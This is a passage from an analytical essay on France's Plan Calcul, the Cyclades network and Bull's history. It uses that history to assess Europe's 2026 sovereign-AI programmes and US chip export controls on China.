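When Atos ran into financial trouble, the government moved to keep these computers under French control. Atos (2025) announced a state offer of up to €410 million for its advanced computing business. The offer excluded Vision AI, a video-analysis unit that had contributed more than a third of the operating margin of the business originally for sale. According to Atos (2026), the sale closed on 31 March 2026 for up to €404 million, of which €104 million is conditional, and made the state Bull's sole shareholder.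 The Brussels Times' *French Government completes buyout of Atos' strategic operations* puts Bull's 2025 revenue at €720 million and its staff at around 3,000.

Bull has since won a contract worth more than half its annual revenue. 24matins' *Bull livrera LUMI-AI, un supercalculateur européen en Finlande de 387,8 millions d'euros* (2026) reports that EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, and a consortium based in Finland chose Bull to build a supercomputer for AI. In October 2026 Bull opened a new building at its Angers plant, the only plant in Europe that makes supercomputers. Boero's *"On ne pouvait pas décaler", comment Bull a reconstruit son usine* (2026) reports that the €80 million project doubles the site's capacity and opens the site to the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn.

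### IRIA and the Cyclades network

As part of the Plan Calcul, the government also founded IRIA, a research institute for computer science and automatic control, in 1967. It was based at Rocquencourt, near Paris, on a site that NATO's military command had just left. IRIA became INRIA in 1979 and is still France's national institute for computer science.

IRIA's most influential early project was Cyclades, a network that Louis Pouzin began building in 1972 to connect computers of different makes. The project grew out of visits to the United States, where officials from the Délégation and the telephone administration's research centre had seen the Arpanet, a research network funded by the American military. CII already had a link to the Arpanet through Elie, who had gone to the University of California, Los Angeles, in the late 1960s and worked with the group that wrote the network's protocols,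 the rules by which computers exchange data.

Cyclades sent data as datagrams. The sending computer cut a message into packets and wrote the full destination address on each one. The network then forwarded every packet separately, without reserving a route or keeping a record of the exchange. Packets could arrive out of order, arrive twice or go missing, and the computers at each end had to sort them and resend lost ones. This kept the network simple. It also made it easier to join to another network, because neither depended on how the other handled a message. In the Arpanet, the network itself handled ordering and reliable delivery.

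Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn drew on this work when they published their design for connecting networks in 1974. Gérard Le Lann, a member of Pouzin's team, had worked with Cerf at Stanford. The Internet Protocol (IP) still carries datagrams, and another protocol, TCP, runs on the computers at each end to put packets in order and replace lost ones. Marinica and Shapiro (2015), who interviewed Pouzin, describe the datagram as the basis of the internet's protocols. According to *Europe has a story to tell*, Pouzin also coined the word "catenet" for a network of networks, though "internet" became the usual term.

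Cyclades lost its main sponsor when the government closed the Délégation. It then lost its best route into industry when Unidata ended. Elie had helped design a network architecture for Unidata similar to that of Cyclades, and he says Siemens and Philips were ready to adopt it. After the merger, his team had to adapt to Honeywell, which in his view had no idea what the internet would become.

The telephone administration, meanwhile, was growing richer and had its own experimental network, RCP. It preferred virtual circuits, in which the network sets up a path before any data moves and is responsible for delivering everything in order. This suited an operator that had to guarantee the quality of the service it sold. Picard says RCP and Cyclades had every reason not to converge, because their aims differed and both teams were working at full speed. Interstices' *L'Europe des réseaux dans les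 années 1970, entre coopérations et rivalités* describes the same conflict at European level, where the Euronet project gave the telephone administrations the leading role. France opened Transpac, a public network based on virtual circuits, in 1978, and Cyclades shut down in 1981.

The Plan Calcul deserves direct credit for Cyclades, since its institute housed the project and its administrators supported it, but it deserves less for the internet. Pouzin was improving on American and British ideas, and the Americans had the money and the users to develop his further. French manufacturers gained little from either, since a network open to every make of computer was unlikely to favour a national champion. Printz, who worked at Bull, complains that INRIA was useless to him and calls this a complete betrayal of the purpose the Plan Calcul had given it.

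## The precedent in current arguments about sovereign AI and chip controls

### Who cites the Plan Calcul

Few writers on AI seem to mention the Plan Calcul or Unidata by name, though many make arguments to which the case is relevant. One who does is the economist Barry Eichengreen, in Project Syndicate's *Will US Export Restrictions Work?* (2025). He uses France in the 1960s to consider how the US restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, in place since October 2022, might turn out. He thinks the Plan Calcul failed because officials micromanaged CII, excluded Bull and relied on government contracts that let the company "stay fat and lazy". But he thinks the 1960s American restrictions on France failed too, since they delayed the French hydrogen bomb only briefly.

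Parts of Eichengreen's history are shaky. He dates the refusal of the computers to 1964, earlier than either date historians give, and overlooks Britain's hydrogen bomb. He says the plan failed to make France a leader in high-speed computers, which it had barely attempted. He also treats CII's reliance on public customers as a strategy, though it resulted mostly from failing to win private ones. His criticism of the plan's management holds up better and would give a critic of European AI policy most of their argument, though he does not apply it to Europe himself.

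In *Souveraineté numérique, une occasion manquée* (Krim, 2023), an article in the journal *Annales des Mines*, the French internet entrepreneur Tariq Krim treats the plan more as the start of a success. He writes that France became one of the world's digital leaders after the Plan Calcul, citing Minitel, the online service that ran over the Transpac network, and an early French microcomputer built around an Intel processor. He blames the later decline on the break-up of the French telecoms industry, the state's habit of handing its software to consultants, and start-ups' dependence on American platforms. The article is about digital sovereignty in general and barely discusses AI.

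The Plan Calcul contributed little to Krim's examples. A small private firm built the microcomputer, and Transpac came from the telephone administration, whose technology had prevailed over the plan's own Cyclades network. If anything, the examples suggest that France did well at national networks, where one public body decided what to build and paid for it, while CII had no such customer.

### European AI programmes in late 2026

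On 12 June 2026 the White House restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. This gave European governments, which had been talking about sovereign AI for years, a new reason to want it. European businesses that had begun to rely on the models lost access overnight, according to Bradford's *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026). In its reply to the Assemblée nationale, the French government said that Washington would probably have to adjust the decision within days. It also promised to invest more in sovereign AI, in line with its earlier plans.

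The most ambitious French proposal, Plan Prométhée, came from four writers, not the government. They published it in the journal *Le Grand Continent* in July 2026 as a way for France to enter the race for the most capable AI models within three years. Their September article on the financing, *Le prix de l'indépendance à l'âge de l'IA* (Claret-Trentelivres, Doan et al., 2026), puts the cost at €620 billion over three years, or roughly 7% of French GDP a year, and proposes raising several hundred billion of it from private investors at home and abroad. It opens by promising strategic independence, much as the Plan Calcul did, but without mentioning that plan.

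Official targets are lower. President Macron wants one gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028, at a cost of about €50 billion over five years, according to Njeh's *IA : Macron veut doter l'Europe d'un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* (2026). In July, the EU opened a call for bidders for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). The European Commission planned its Tech Sovereignty Package, the legislative side of this effort, around a new law on cloud computing and AI and a revised EU Chips Act.

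On 2 December, France, Germany and five other countries launched a joint laboratory with the Commission, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) says it will pool public computing power and private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that it will be a non-profit body with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

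Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the nearest thing Europe has to a national champion in AI. It publishes many of its models with open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers.

### Whether Europe is repeating the Plan Calcul

The French state chose CII as its champion for the sake of independence, not for its skill at selling computers. Protected orders did not make CII competitive, and national interests then broke up Unidata, the consortium that was supposed to rescue it. The argument from failure is that European AI policy has the same features and will fail in the same way.

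The historical premises are mostly sound, although it matters that ministries often resisted buying from CII and that Unidata was still working when France left. Most of the doubt is about whether Europe is doing the same thing again.

Mistral is not a close parallel to CII. Officials assembled CII from two firms with little experience of business customers, whereas Mistral's founders were researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta who raised private money and found customers before politicians took much interest. Mistral's website advertises support for its new data centres from the shipping group CMA CGM and the travel-booking company Amadeus. These endorsements prove little about the quality of its models, but CII lacked private customers of that size.

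The resemblance may grow, however. Macron defends the one-gigawatt target partly by arguing that it would keep Mistral in the competition, and he wants some computing capacity reserved for European companies. With this support from the president, Mistral is on its way to becoming a national champion, whatever its origins.

Other programmes back several contenders. TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026) reports that SPRIND, Germany's innovation agency, is running a €125 million competition for new AI laboratories. SPRIND hopes to end up with three. EFAI looks more like IRIA, the plan's research institute, than like CII. It could do useful research without selling anything, but it would then need companies able to use the results, and French manufacturers made little use of IRIA's best work.

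There are also some protected orders, so far on a small scale. The French state has given €20 million to a group that includes Bull, Thales and the CEA to build cloud and AI services for sensitive data by the end of 2028 (Loupia, 2026, *La France finance un consortium pour développer son cloud de confiance*). This is closer to the CEA's purchases of Bull supercomputers than to the Plan Calcul, provided that the ministries and hospitals holding such data want the service. If they prefer an American one, the state will repeat its quarrel with the Transport Ministry over the air-traffic computer.

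Customers are also less tied to their suppliers than in the 1960s. A bank that left IBM had to rewrite its programs, while a company today can often replace one AI model with another after a few weeks of testing. That makes it easier for Mistral both to win customers from the Americans and to lose them again. Open weights give customers more security, because no government can switch off a model they have already downloaded. But Chinese laboratories also publish open weights, and their best models are stronger than Mistral's, so a customer who only wants protection from an American cut-off does not have to buy from a European company.

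National interests are still a problem. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that France failed to get EU money for Arcadia, a military AI programme involving Mistral, Thales and Safran, because it seemed too French. The shortlisted bidders included about ten manufacturers from several countries. Brussels was right to be wary of funding a French champion, but a rule that rewards bids for the number of countries involved could produce something like Unidata, with duplicated work and nobody in charge. The plan for seven gigafactories carries a similar risk, because seven sites will please more governments than two would but may be less useful for training one very large model.

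The closest parallel with the 1960s is the shortage of money. CII's first subsidy was about a fiftieth of what IBM is usually said to have spent on the System/360. In June 2026 the French government announced €655 million for AI, which Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard sur l'IA ?* (2026) calls derisory beside the hundreds of billions spent in the United States. Even if the American figure were only €200 billion, the French sum would be about one three-hundredth of it. This comparison is rough, because it sets one government announcement against a whole country's investment and leaves out Mistral's private funding. Macron's €50 billion would narrow the gap if the money were found. So would Plan Prométhée, though Atlantico's *Compétition mondiale sur l'IA, la France dans un corner auto-infligé* (2026) doubts that the funding exists and predicts that American companies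 will capture much of the value.

That value would go largely to Nvidia. *Getting control where we can* (Gerut, 2026) points out that most of the chips available for sovereign AI are American. An American export licence is the kind of permission that sovereignty is supposed to make unnecessary. The danger is slower than the one Europe faced in June, because chips that are already installed would keep working if sales stopped. But Europe would fall behind as its rivals bought newer ones.

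The strongest reasons to predict failure therefore have little to do with state backing. General Electric and RCA, neither of them a national champion, also gave up competing with IBM. A privately funded European laboratory with a fiftieth of its rivals' budget would face much the same difficulties as a public one.

### Airbus and the case for persistence

Airbus is the obvious counterexample. France and West Germany set it up in 1970, and its first airliner, the A300, entered service in 1974, the year the first Unidata computers came out. Airbus received almost no orders for more than a year in the mid-1970s, but the governments kept paying, and the company eventually became Boeing's equal.

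Airbus had advantages that Unidata lacked, besides the fact that no partner could build the aircraft alone. One organisation sold the A300 everywhere. The aircraft also filled a gap, since no American manufacturer then offered a twin-engine wide-body airliner. Airbus did not insist on making everything in Europe, and the engines came from General Electric, the company that had bought Bull. Relying on an American component evidently did not prevent success, but General Electric wanted to sell engines and the US government allowed it to. Europe cannot take either condition for granted with AI chips.

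It is harder to see what an Airbus of AI would build. An airliner can sell for decades, so a late entrant has time to recover its costs, while a leading AI model is out of date within months. Partners also cannot divide the training of a model the way they divided the A300, whose wings and fuselage were made in different countries. They can pool money and computing power, as EFAI intends, but each government would still own its data centres and could take them out of the project, as Siemens took its computers with it when it left Unidata.

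A proposed, privately funded chip design centre may be a better candidate. European companies discussed it at the December summit where EFAI was launched. It would serve the robotics, defence, aerospace and car industries and produce its first designs by 2028. Kitson (2026), in *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap*, lists Siemens and Airbus among the signatories of the accompanying statement and notes that detailed funding plans are not yet settled. The centre's future customers would help specify the product, which hardly happened at CII.

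Supporters of sovereign AI could also draw the opposite lesson from the French case, that France gave up too early. Allègre and some of CII's engineers take this view, and Airbus shows that patience can work. But computer companies in neighbouring countries did carry on, and their record is discouraging. Fujitsu bought most of Britain's ICL in 1990, and Siemens moved its computer business into a joint company with Fujitsu in 1999. If Unidata had survived 1975, it might have done better for a decade and then lost its independence too.

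Europe may not have the option of being patient this time. *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (Euronews, 2026) reports that estimate from an EU envoy, and several of those months will pass before EFAI opens. A programme that needs ten years of support is already too late if the envoy is right. But if the deadline is exaggerated to hurry governments along, it is a poor basis for five-year spending plans.

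### Whether chip controls create rivals

The other argument by analogy is that American refusals pushed France to build its own computers, so chip controls will strengthen Chinese competitors. This argument is usually made without citing France. Lewis's *H200*, for example, lists cases from satellites to drones but not France. The argument also needs separate evidence for three claims: that denial prompts a programme, that the programme succeeds, and that denial fails to stop the military use.

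Denying a country technology tends to prompt a national programme, or at least to enlarge one. The refusal to supply supercomputers added urgency to French plans that the sale of Bull had already set in motion, and the French government responded to the cut-off of June 2026 by promising more of what it was already doing. China likewise had large chip subsidies well before the chip controls of 2022, and Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, cites reports of a further phase of state funding worth up to €60 billion. Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, blames the controls for pushing China to build its own AI industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in selling chips, calls the controls a failure in Dyos (2025), *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*.

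Lifting the controls would not necessarily end the Chinese programme. France continued with the Plan Calcul even after the compromise of October 1966 allowed nearly all French buyers to purchase American computers again. China has gone further and, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, has itself banned American AI chips to promote domestic ones.

The outcome of the French programme weakens its use as an argument against controls, because CII never became a serious rival to IBM. Lewis gives better examples of success. Turkey built a drone industry after Washington refused to sell it drones, and European firms, with EU subsidies, learned to make satellite parts that had previously come from the United States. These products were narrower in scope than a full range of computers, and their makers had buyers who particularly wanted something free of American restrictions.

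China also has advantages that France lacked. CII had only a small share of one national market. China's market is big enough for its chip makers to gain experience and spread their costs, and the controls keep their strongest competitor out of much of it, which the embargo never did for CII. China also has a huge electronics industry and far more engineers than France had. According to Lewis, it now ranks third in the world in chip production.

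But the controls on China are also much harsher. As Eichengreen notes, they cover chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips fast enough to keep them busy. Sescosem faced no such controls on buying American equipment. Huawei has compensated by connecting many weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's comparable system, and uses far more electricity. The system was impressive in 2025, but it does not show that Huawei can make enough chips to replace Nvidia's.

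Chinese AI models are weaker evidence of progress in Chinese chips than they appear. Eichengreen cites DeepSeek, whose model surprised American companies in January 2025, as a sign that the controls are failing. But DeepSeek trained that model on Nvidia chips designed to comply with an early version of the rules, so its success reflects Chinese software and gaps in the controls more than Chinese chips.

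The French case is most useful to critics of chip controls aimed at military use. France tested its hydrogen bomb in 1968, and the embargo probably delayed the test by months at most. Lewis argues similarly that Chinese engineers could combine permitted chips or use older ones for military purposes.

Supporters of the chip controls can reply that a hydrogen bomb is a poor model for AI. The French were missing an idea, and once Carayol had supplied it they needed only limited calculation. Developers of advanced AI need more computing power for each new generation. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which argues that the controls are about AI and not chips, says GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 processors and cites estimates that the number could reach millions by 2030. A shortage on that scale would hold developers back every year, and even a delay of a year or two might be worthwhile. It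 would do much less to stop a drone from recognising a target, because a small model on an old chip can do that.

The longer Cold War record is open to both readings. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* says that CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc, "worked" for all practical purposes. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway, and that the growing list of controlled goods weakened enforcement and encouraged allies to defect. Soviet computing fits parts of both accounts. From the late 1960s the Soviet bloc copied IBM's System/360 despite the embargo, but its computers were still years behind American ones when the Cold War ended.
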